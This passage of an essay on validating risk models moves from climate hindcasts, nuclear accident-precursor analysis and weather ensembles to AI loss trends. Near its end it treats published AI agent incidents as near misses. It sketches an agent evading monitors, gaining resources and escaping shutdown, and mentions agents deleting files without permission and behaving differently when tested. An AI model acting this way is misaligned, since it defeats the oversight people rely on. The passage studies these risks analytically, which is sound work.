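The best-known example is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. The scenario that Hansen's team called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent. Forcing in that scenario grew 27 percent faster than it really did, mainly because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases that include old refrigerants. Adjusting for the excess forcing, by dividing 1.54 by 1.27, leaves about 21 percent too much warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations.

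The adjustment applied the same formula to every projection and caused one that had passed to fail, which is some reassurance because adjustments made after the fact can easily become excuses. The projection that failed, made by J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, had matched observed temperatures better than almost any other. It scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than predicting no change. After the adjustment it scored 0.41. Like several other models from the 1970s, Mitchell's ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made its response too strong. These models also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too weak and cancelled out the first error.

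The separation matters because different users need different parts of the model. A government that wants to know what a given emissions cut would achieve relies on the physics, which can be right even if the guess about emissions is wrong. Someone planning a sea wall for 2050 needs both the physics and the emissions guess to be right.

RealClimate (2019), a blog run by climate scientists, took the results as evidence that the models were right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global average temperature. But the 17 passes and failures are not independent, because some are different scenarios from the same model and all are tested against the same warming planet. The average score of 0.69 is also measured against a projection of no change, which is easy to beat today. It was harder to beat in 1970, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. Extending the recent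 trend would have predicted more cooling, while the physics-based models correctly predicted warming.

### The last ice age as a test

Modellers can use ancient climates to test how a climate model simulates large warming, without waiting for that warming to happen. They can estimate the greenhouse gases, ice sheets and sunlight of a distant period, run the model under those conditions, and compare the simulated temperatures with those inferred from proxies such as the chemistry of fossil shells.

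CESM2, a climate model developed at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reproduced the warming of the modern era reasonably well. Its climate sensitivity, the long-run warming after carbon dioxide doubles, was 5.3°C, compared with 3 to 4°C in its predecessors. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, ran it for the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. The simulated planet was more than 11°C colder than before industrialisation, whereas proxies suggest the real cooling was about 6°C.

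Zhu and colleagues attributed the extra cold to the clouds in the new atmosphere model, which responded to cooling by making the planet reflect too much additional sunlight. In the modern record, the cooling effect of pollution can hide a response that is too strong, as in model B above. Industrial pollution did not exist 21,000 years ago, so it could not hide the response in that period.

CESM2 also failed when tested on the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago, when the planet was far warmer than it is now. It made parts of the tropics hotter than 55°C, too hot for the plants whose fossils come from there. An earlier version, CESM1.2, with a sensitivity of 4.2°C, had simulated the period's temperatures remarkably well, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Some Of The Latest Climate Models Provide Unrealistically High Projections* (2020). Either set of proxies could be wrong, but a sound model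 would look too sensitive in both tests only if there were two unrelated errors, one in the shells from a cold climate and one in the evidence from a hot one.

The failure also helped the developers find the fault. In a follow-up study, *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* (2022), the same group swapped cloud formulas in and out and traced most of the problem to a cap on the number of ice particles in clouds and to overly long time steps. The repaired version has a sensitivity of about 4°C and still matches the twentieth century. It now matches the ice age too, but the group used the ice age to repair it, so a validator would have to test it on another period.

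Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a world with ice sheets over Canada may respond to carbon dioxide differently from a warmer one. A model could simulate the ice age correctly and still be wrong about the next century.

### Hot models and the IPCC

CESM2 was not the only model with a high sensitivity. Modelling centres around the world run their models under common conditions in a series of comparisons. The sixth, CMIP6, supplied simulations for the 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2* reports that sensitivities in CMIP6 ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a much wider range than in earlier comparisons. Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, gives the traditional range as 1.5 to 4.5°C.

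Earlier IPCC reports had largely treated the spread of the models as a guide to the spread of possible futures. Doing so in 2021 would have given several models with doubtful climate sensitivities as much weight as the others. The IPCC instead estimated climate sensitivity from several kinds of evidence, including the physics of clouds, the observed warming and ancient climates. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. It then used this estimate and the models' success in matching recent warming to adjust the models' projections of global temperature.

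The panel kept the hot models. It organised much of its regional information by the amount of warming, such as how rainfall changes in a world 2°C warmer, and a model that reaches 2°C too early can still be informative about that world. Hot models also helped the panel describe unlikely but very damaging futures, which matter a great deal for risk.

Once modellers have used recent warming to weight their projections, they can no longer use the match with recent warming as an independent check on the result. The IPCC probably made the right choice, because correcting a known error was better than keeping an independent test that half the models would distort.

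### Emergent constraints

Scientists can't yet measure the warming of the next century, but it may be related to something they can measure now. They look for a quantity that varies between climate models and correlates with the models' sensitivity. Then they measure that quantity in the real world and use the correlation to estimate the real climate's sensitivity. Climate scientists call this an emergent constraint because the relationship emerges from the collection of models.

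Suppose, with invented numbers, that low clouds thin out in warm years, and that each model has a thinning score from 1 to 5. Across the models, sensitivity follows the line

sensitivity = 1.5 + 0.75 × thinning score

A model that scores 1 has a sensitivity of about 2.25°C, and one that scores 5 has about 5.25°C. Satellite measurements then put the real score at 2, give or take 0.5. On the line, that corresponds to a sensitivity of 3°C, give or take about 0.4, whereas the models alone left a range of three degrees. Scatter around the line would widen the uncertainty somewhat.

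The method works only if the real Earth lies on a line drawn through imperfect models. In 2020 Manuel Schlund and colleagues retested 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity with the CMIP6 models, and most fitted worse than they had with the previous generation. In terms of the sketch, the developers had changed how clouds over the Southern Ocean behave, so a model could now score 2 on thinning and still have a sensitivity of 5°C. The thinning score had been a proxy for all cloud behaviour only because the older models happened to treat other clouds alike.

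Chance also produces false constraints. Across 30 independent models, an unrelated quantity will show a correlation stronger than 0.36, positive or negative, about one time in 20, so a researcher who tries 200 unrelated quantities should expect about ten such correlations. Checking whether a relationship also holds in the new generation of models is a natural out-of-sample test.

One of the oldest constraints has survived it. As snow melts, darker ground absorbs more sunlight, and models that show a strong effect during the spring melt also show a strong one under long-term warming. The same process operates on the same ground in both cases. A constraint whose mechanism is this close to its target deserves more trust than one found by searching.

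### Why agreement among models can mislead

Agreement among thirty climate models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. Modelling centres borrow code from one another, hire one another's former staff and rely on the same textbooks. Britain's HadGEM3 and UKESM1 and Australia's ACCESS-CM2, for example, all use an atmosphere model from the UK Met Office, and all three have climate sensitivities well above 4°C. Counting them as three separate findings would exaggerate the evidence for a high sensitivity.

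A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra models. If there are n models, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of 30 models have a correlation of 0.2, the models are equivalent to 4.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.9, and adding more models can never raise that number above 2. If a single model is typically wrong by 1°C, the average of 30 would be off by about 0.18°C if their errors were independent, but by 0.72°C if the correlation were 0.5.

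Nobody knows r exactly, because measuring it would require knowing the models' errors about the future. That is a reason to look for cases where the models' results match one another but not the observations. In 2025 Isla Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce decades-long trends. Since about 1980, the eastern tropical Pacific and much of the Southern Ocean have warmed little or cooled, while most models show them warming. In dry regions, the air has not gained as much moisture as models suggest it should have.

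The ocean discrepancy could be a rare swing of natural variability, which researchers examine by running one model many times from slightly different starting points. If it is instead an error the models share, they could get the global average wrong later even though they have it right so far, because the pattern of ocean warming changes the clouds, and the clouds change how much the whole planet warms. Parker's warning against trusting one output because another succeeded applies here.

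### What AI has instead of physics

Climate modellers can rely on the conservation of energy, which held in the ice age and will hold in 2100. Nobody has a comparable law that predicts which dangerous tasks an AI system will be able to do after a given amount of training, so modellers of AI risk mostly extend trends.

The study of pretraining loss comes closest to physics. An AI company first trains a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words, looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.4 gives 0.92, and a probability of 1 gives zero. The average over many tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity.

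Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between this loss and the amount of computing and data used in training. Under the usual laws, each further improvement takes more computing and data than the last, so the loss should fall more and more slowly unless the amounts used grow ever faster.

AI companies usually keep their models' losses secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should base shared safety standards on such figures. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and a more recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics had about 0.76.

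Two days later the research organisation METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The lines join at the date that best fits the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

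A forecaster who had fitted a line to the data through 2025 would have predicted 2026 very badly, despite a good fit and plenty of data by the standards of this field. The new line falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

This test is retrospective, because the data was secret and nobody outside OpenAI could have published that forecast. METR also chose the date of the break after seeing the later points, and a bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one. That probably doesn't fully explain a sevenfold change in slope, but there are few points after the bend, so the figure of 7.1 is less precise than it looks.

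### What may have caused the break

The measurement might be at fault. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If nobody corrected for this, later models would look worse than they are, because longer tokens are harder to predict. That would make the early line too flat and exaggerate the acceleration. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026.

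The LessWrong forum commenter gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits well with Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the line might continue or get steeper. The 13 losses are compatible with both explanations.

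Other measures of AI progress have also accelerated. The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single Capabilities Index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system completes half the time, began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested trend curves on data they were not fitted to and found an acceleration in three of four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

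Industry-wide trends can also hide what happened at each company. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company may have had just one speed-up, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Someone looking only at the leading score at each date could mistake these separate speed-ups for repeated acceleration across the industry.

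### Consequences for risk models built on trends

Suppose a risk model assumes that serious danger begins at a loss of 0.70, near the level at which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. Starting from 0.76, the loss would reach 0.70 in 2.7 years on the old trend and in less than five months on the new one. A safety team that relied on the old trend would expect the danger more than two years too late, even if everything else in the risk model were right.

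Small differences in growth rates have a similar effect over time. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR's time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. After two years, threefold growth multiplies the horizon by 9 and tenfold growth by 100.

A modeller can reduce this problem by tying the danger to a measured capability instead of a date. A claim such as "Risk rises when AI systems can do this task unaided" stays useful after the trend breaks, as long as somebody keeps running the test. The modeller can then forecast the date separately under the old slope, the new slope and a further break. People had to revise one trend or another in 2024, 2025 and 2026, so a five-year projection that assumes no break needs justification.

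We could forecast loss correctly and still not know how capable the systems will be. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Ivanov (2026) tried to measure the gap using open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with equal loss, capability still rose over time at 52 percent of the speed of the best such models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. The link between loss and capability therefore resembles an emergent constraint that held until developers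 changed how they built the models.

AI forecasters could still copy the climate study's most useful step, scoring the response separately from the inputs. For AI, the input is mainly computing power, and the response is how much the loss falls, or capability rises, for each increase in computing power. If a forecast failed because a company bought more chips than expected, the model's estimate of the response could still be right, whereas a failure because each chip achieved more than expected would point to a structural error. The response is poorly known. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

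Raschka asked for OpenAI's chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of the date. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI mainly scaled up, and a forecaster who knew its spending plans could have predicted the drop. If they lie well below that curve, OpenAI found better methods, and a scaling law fitted to the older models would not have predicted the drop either.

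## Third step: use near misses and simulated histories

Event counts and hindcasts both depend on the one history that happened. Validators can get more evidence from that history by studying near misses, which are events that went part of the way to a disaster and stopped. Validators can also simulate other histories that might have happened. Nuclear engineers have done the most with near misses, and weather researchers have done the most with simulations.

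### How engineers calculated the risk of a meltdown

In 1975 the United States had about 50 commercial reactors and roughly 200 reactor-years of experience, with no core melts. That record could exclude only risks above about 1.5 percent per reactor per year. The government wanted a much finer estimate, so it paid Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to direct a study that would build the risk up from its parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US reactors, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The study took three years and cost about four million dollars.

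Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Some branches end safely and others in a melted core. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency cooling system has two pumps and needs only one. Each pump fails 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000 if the failures are independent. A valve that both pumps need also sticks 1 time in 10,000. The fault tree adds these to give a failure chance of 2 in 10,000. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, the event tree then gives

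1/1,000 × 2/10,000 = 2 core melts in 10 million reactor-years

The engineers can estimate how often a core will melt without ever seeing it happen, because they have plenty of records of how often pumps and valves fail. When Rasmussen's team added up the rates for all the paths they had found, they got one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, a rate engineers call the core damage frequency. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that a reactor that is still running has never had such an accident. Its operators therefore can't check the figure against the reactor's own past.

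The weak point is the multiplication, which assumes that the pumps fail independently. In 1975 operators at the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin found that tiny resin beads had leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps. If one pump failure in ten has a cause that also disables the other pump, the cooling system in the example fails about 12 times in 10,000 instead of 2. Leaving out shared causes is a structural error that better data on individual pumps won't fix.

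A missing branch also makes the estimate less reliable. Rasmussen's team admitted that no one could prove the study covered every accident path, but thought their systematic search made a serious omission unlikely. An NRC history of the study is more guarded, describing the odds from fault trees as realistic only when the engineers had enough data and imagination.

### Fifty years of accidents since

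We can compare the estimate with what happened. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years worldwide. The three are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima in Japan (2011), and the total is five if we count the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately.

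At one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, 15,000 reactor-years should produce 0.75 on average. If accidents are independent, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly k of them when the average is m:

m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

With m = 0.75, the chances of zero, one and two accidents are 47, 35 and 13 percent. That leaves 4 percent for three or more, which seems to count against the 1975 estimate, though the result depends heavily on what we count. The reactor-years in the last three rows below are rough totals up to 2026.

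| What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Fukushima reactor separately | 5 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| Fukushima once | 3 | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4% |
| The same, up to 2026 | 3 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 8% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 20,000 | 1.0 | 26% |
| US reactors only | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |

The first row is the least defensible, because the formula assumes the accidents are independent and one tsunami disabled all three reactors. There is a good case for leaving out Chernobyl, a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team never studied. But we should then also remove the reactor-years of other unstudied designs, which would lower the 26 percent somewhat. Counting in 2012, just after an accident, also makes the rate look high.

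Rose and Sweeting (2016) used the accident record to estimate a rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, 5.4 times the 1975 rate. They expected more than one core melt in the following decade. None occurred, but with about 440 reactors in the world, their rate implied a 30 percent chance of that outcome. They took their data from a newspaper and an academic's list because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no public list of nuclear accidents. The estimated probability also depends heavily on how an accident is defined. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) gives the chance of an accident somewhere in the world over five years as 14 percent for the top level of the IAEA's severity scale and 67 percent for level 4 and above.

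Most statisticians who have tried this comparison think the industry's calculations are too optimistic. Raju (2014) concluded in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that the record rules them out with very high confidence, and *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that almost all earlier studies agreed that such calculations greatly understate the risk. However, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (the report number of the 1975 study) judged that accident consistent with the study's probability for a radioactive release of that kind, even though it happened after only about 400 US reactor-years.

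The 1975 estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of three to five. That is a respectable result given that the engineers had no core melts to learn from, but it would be a serious error in a safety certificate.

### Turning an incident into a probability

Three accidents are very few to learn from, but reactors have had thousands of smaller failures. In 1978 a committee that had reviewed the Reactor Safety Study told the NRC to apply the study's methods to such incidents as they occurred. This led to the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which the NRC still runs. A precursor is a near miss in which part of a chain of events that could lead to core damage happened.

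The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Operators must report certain failures to the NRC. Screeners reject about 85 percent of the reports, and an analyst models each remaining incident on a computer model of the plant where it happened. The analyst marks whatever failed as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate, and calculates the chance that the core would have been damaged.

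Suppose that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. The plant has two emergency generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and if both fail, the crew has a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. Normally the chance of core damage after a power cut is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 25,000

In this storm one generator failed, so the analyst replaces its 1/50 probability of failure with 1. The probability of core damage becomes 1 in 500, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability.

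Sometimes a generator turns out to have been broken for three months, but no storm cut the plant's outside power in that time. The analyst then multiplies the extra danger the fault would have posed in a power cut by the chance of a power cut during those months. If the plant loses outside power once in 20 years, the added risk is about 1 in 40,000. An equipment fault counts as a precursor if it adds a risk of at least one in a million, and any incident counts as "significant" if it adds at least one in a thousand.

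### What the totals showed

For the first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 incident reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. They added up the conditional probabilities and divided by the reactor-years, which gave 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate was 0.05 per 1,000 reactor-years, although it was for core melt, a somewhat narrower category.

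A few incidents dominate that total. The scores in the NRC's current list add up to about 2.0 for 1969 to 1979, with Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was actually damaged. A fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started by using a candle to look for air leaks, contributes 0.4. Rancho Seco in California contributes 0.3. Someone there dropped a light bulb into a control panel, and the short circuit gave operators false readings while a steam generator boiled dry. The other 39 significant precursors add a combined 0.3.

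An industry review called the total 30 times too high, according to *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memo (Minogue, 1983). But the reviewers counted reactor-years up to 1982 without looking for any precursors after 1979, which automatically lowers the rate. They also assumed that repairs made after the accidents would work. *Board Notification* (Purple, 1982), sent to the NRC's licensing boards, similarly estimated that required changes should remove about 85 percent of the risk in the report.

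A forecast can reasonably exclude an accident if someone has fixed its cause, but this is easy to overdo. The next accident will also have a cause that someone fixes afterwards. An analyst who excludes every past accident for this reason will always conclude that the present is safe.

Minogue was more worried about the method. Results further along an event tree depend more on calculation and less on observation, so the total was the least reliable number in the report. The company whose staff had done the work commissioned its own review, *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, in which Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983) agreed. They recommended treating the total as an indicator of past performance and using the scores mainly to rank incidents.

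Later experience supports that caution. US reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another core damage accident. Even at the lowest rate in the 1982 report, we would expect about eight, and the chance of none would be less than 1 in 2,000. Either the estimate was too high or safety improved a lot. Minogue gives a preliminary figure for 1980 and 1981 of 0.25 per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, having no accidents would be unsurprising.

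Precursors have become rarer too. The list the NRC published in 2024 has no significant precursors after 2002. The agency warns that changes in screening and calculation affect the trend, and that nobody should judge safety from it alone.

The program's most useful result may be the list of incidents itself. One of the program's aims is to find accident paths that risk models miss, and Minogue thought the Rancho Seco incident arguably belonged to a class that the models had not previously covered. A single incident can reveal a missing path, even when there are far too few incidents to estimate a rate.

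### Simulating winters that never happened

Because the climate is changing, weather researchers can't wait for near misses to accumulate. They can instead run a climate model many times from slightly different starting points. Each run produces a different sequence of storms in the same climate, and together the runs are called a large ensemble.

In January 2014 south-east England had 30 percent more rain than in any previous January for over a century, and the Thames valley flooded. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, asked whether anyone could have anticipated it. They named their method UNSEEN, for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles". The weather record for 1980 to 2015 gave them 210 winter months (October to March). They took another 22,400 simulated winter months from the UK Met Office's forecasting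 system, all starting from observed conditions in those years.

Before using the simulations, Thompson and colleagues checked whether the model's rain resembled real rain. They drew thousands of samples from the simulations, each as long as the real record, and calculated four numbers for each sample: the average, the spread, the lopsidedness and the weight of the tails. A region passed if all four of its real values fell within the middle 95 percent of the simulated ones. South-east England, the Midlands, East Anglia and north-east England passed. The two western regions, which include Wales, failed, so the researchers left them out. The model may have failed there because its 60-kilometre boxes are too coarse to represent how hills increase rainfall.

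In the simulations, 7 percent of winters in south-east England had at least one month that beat the region's rainfall record for that month, which amounts to about an even chance of a new record within ten years. The chance of a record in at least one of the four regions was 34 percent per winter. Some of the wettest simulated months came from wind patterns not normally associated with heavy rain in Britain, which suggests that the same harm could also arise in new ways.

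The 7 percent estimate deserves a good deal of trust because it concerns events only slightly beyond the record, and because a calculation with rainfall data back to 1880 gave 6 percent. Estimates for much rarer events deserve less. Thirty-five years of rainfall data can show that a model's average is wrong, but they contain almost no information about a once-in-a-thousand-years month, so a model could pass all four checks and still get that month wrong. Thompson and colleagues warn that results from one model may be overconfident. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* adds that many large ensembles use models too coarse for some extremes, and recommends combining the ensembles with older records and other evidence.

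### Letting one model play the part of reality

Simulations can also test a forecasting method without waiting decades for the real outcome. In a perfect-model test, researchers pick one climate model and treat its output as the real world. They use the method to forecast that model's "future" from only its "past" and the other models, then compare the forecast with what the model produced. They repeat this with each model in turn. With 30 models, the method's 90 percent ranges should contain the correct value about 27 times. If they contain it only 15 times, the method is badly overconfident.

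In 2020, Lukas Brunner and colleagues used this kind of test to check a scheme for giving some climate models more weight than others. They used simulations from the previous generation of models in place of real observations. If the model standing in for reality shares most of its code with a model that the method can use, the forecast will look better than it should.

But a perfect-model test can't detect an error that all the models share. If every model gets clouds over the Southern Ocean wrong, the pretend Earth has the wrong clouds too, and the method still passes the test. UNSEEN has the same limit, as do the conditional probabilities in the precursor program. More runs reduce a simulation's random error but not its structural errors. Running a nuclear plant model a million times would never have produced resin beads in the feedwater pumps unless someone had included that possibility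 in the model.

### Asking how it could have been worse

Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller in the insurance industry, developed a method that relies less on a finished model. People usually ask how an accident could have gone better, and Woo argued in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019) that they should also ask how it could have gone worse. The analyst starts from a real event, changes one thing at a time, such as the hour, the wind direction or someone's decision, and traces how each change would have affected the damage.

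In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The reactor was at low power, and the operators closed off the leak in time. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed the reactor, worked out what could have happened at full power and warned in a February 1978 memo that the fuel could have been damaged. Thirteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators had not received the warning. That reactor, from the same company, was running at nearly full power, and its core partly melted.

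Dunn needed no failure statistics because he reasoned from one incident and a realistic change to it, but his reasoning gave no probability. The NRC's current list gives the 1977 incident a conditional probability of 1 in 1,000, the lowest that still counts as significant, so a manager ranking incidents by score would have put it near the bottom. An imaginative analyst can picture almost any incident becoming a disaster, so analysts should record how many changes that would take and how likely each one is.

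### AI incidents as near misses

By mid-October 2026, according to a Fortune report that month, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, which work through tasks on their own, did things the company did not want. Most of the cases were from May or June. The nuclear experience makes it fairly clear why these cases can't yet support a rate, even if they look like the start of a precursor program.

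To calculate a rate from the 19 cases, we would need to know how much use they came from. Nineteen cases in 10 million tasks is about two per million, but in 10 billion tasks it is about two per billion. The right unit is also unclear. A reactor-year is a rough measure of exposure, but reactors all do the same job, whereas one agent may be tidying a spreadsheet while another has access to a company's servers. A useful count would separate tasks by what the agent could reach. It would also measure incidents and exposure over the same period, which the nuclear industry's reviewers failed to do in 1982.

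Reporting would also have to be complete. The nuclear analysts began with about 19,400 reports and kept fewer than 1 percent. With AI, outsiders see only the cases that a company noticed and decided to publish. If those are one in ten of all cases, the true number is 190. A company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents and look more dangerous than a rival that isn't looking, so a voluntary count may reflect a company's monitoring and honesty more than its risk. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to report incidents using the same written criteria.

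The hardest part is agreeing on a path from incident to catastrophe. Rasmussen's team could say that a large release of radioactivity required melted fuel, so all their event trees had the same endpoint. AI risk has no common endpoint. Suppose that after a typical incident three more things must go wrong: the agent evades the remaining monitors, it gains resources that people can't easily take back, and nobody stops it in time. An analyst who gives each step a 1 in 10 chance gets a conditional probability of 1 in 1,000. A colleague who gives each step a 1 in 100 chance gets 1 in 1,000,000. Summed over 19 incidents, their estimates are 0.019 and 0.000019, and no existing data could show which is closer to the truth.

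Multiplying the probabilities of the steps may also be wrong, as it was for the pumps. An agent that has fooled one monitor is probably more likely to fool a second, similarly built one. Thousands of copies of the same AI system can run at once, so a single flaw may appear in all of them.

Developers can create simulated histories by running an agent thousands of times in a closed test environment. These runs resemble a large ensemble and should pass a similar check. If agents delete files without permission in 2 percent of simulated tasks but in 0.1 percent of comparable real ones, the simulation gets the rate of a common event wrong, so its estimates for rare events deserve little trust. A match would be weaker evidence than it is for rain, because an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

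A modeller could also run a perfect-model test by inventing a world with a known catastrophe rate, generating incident reports from it, deleting most of them to imitate patchy disclosure, and asking analysts to estimate the rate. If the analysts are off by a factor of 100 when the path to catastrophe is fully specified, their estimate for the real world deserves even less confidence.

Until better data exist, validators can use the published cases to look for missing branches, as Minogue did with Rancho Seco. They can try to trace each case through the risk model's event tree. If an agent got around a safeguard by a route that isn't in the tree, the model has a structural error. Modellers can find such an error from a single incident, without knowing how many tasks ran smoothly.

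## Fourth step: generate scenarios and check what they leave out

Scenarios are descriptions of courses of events that analysts use as inputs. They let analysts look for branches missing from a risk model before an incident reveals them. Touzet and colleagues argue that a modeller needs both scenarios, to get a full picture of the risk, and estimates, to help people weigh a safeguard against its cost.

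### Four ways to make scenarios

The simplest way to generate scenarios is to replay history. If the 1918 influenza killed 50 million of the world's 1.8 billion people, the same share of today's population would be about 230 million. Nobody can call such a scenario impossible, because it has happened. But the planner still has to adjust it for antibiotics and air travel, and a replay leaves out every danger that has no precedent.

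A writer can also start from the present and work out, month by month, what would plausibly happen next. Narratives are good at showing how one event leads to another, such as how a government would react to a leak that a company had tried to hide. However, each narrative covers only one sequence of events, and the writer chooses what happens whenever more than one outcome is possible.

Scenarios depend less on who writes them when the analyst combines factors systematically. The analyst lists the main uncertain factors, gives each a few possible levels and considers every combination that doesn't contradict itself. This turns up combinations nobody would have thought to write a story about. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 81 for four factors with three levels each to 59,049 for ten. The method also misses any factor that isn't on the list.

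Analysts can use a computer model to sample thousands of futures and search the results for the ones that matter. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method for this called scenario discovery.

### Searching thousands of futures for failures

Scenario discovery is part of robust decision making, in which analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it would fail. They give each uncertain input a range, define failure, and use a computer to test the plan against thousands of combinations of input values. They mark the runs in which the plan fails. Then an algorithm looks for a "box", a set of limits on a few inputs, that contains many failures and few successes. A common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of an input's range, each time choosing the slice whose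 removal most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs.

Two scores describe the result:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

In an invented example, a city wants to know when its epidemic plan would leave it short of hospital beds. Analysts simulate 1,000 futures, varying how many people each infected person infects (1.5 to 4 on average) and how long the city takes to respond (0 to 10 weeks). The plan fails in 250 of the futures.

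| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infects over 2.5, delay over 4 weeks | 360 | 225 | 90% | 63% |
| Infects over 2.75, delay over 6 weeks | 200 | 160 | 64% | 80% |
| Infects over 3.25, delay over 8 weeks | 60 | 57 | 23% | 95% |

The plan fails in almost every future inside the smallest box, but most of the failures lie outside it. The largest box contains nearly all the failures, along with many futures in which the plan works. Analysts also want a box with few limits, because one with seven is hard for a mayor to use. If they choose the middle box, they should look at the 90 failures outside it, which may have a different cause and need a box of their own.

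Lempert's group used the method to test a Southern California water agency's plan. The plan did badly mainly when the climate became much drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change cut the supply of imported water. Managers can monitor conditions like these much more easily than they can predict the climate of 2040.

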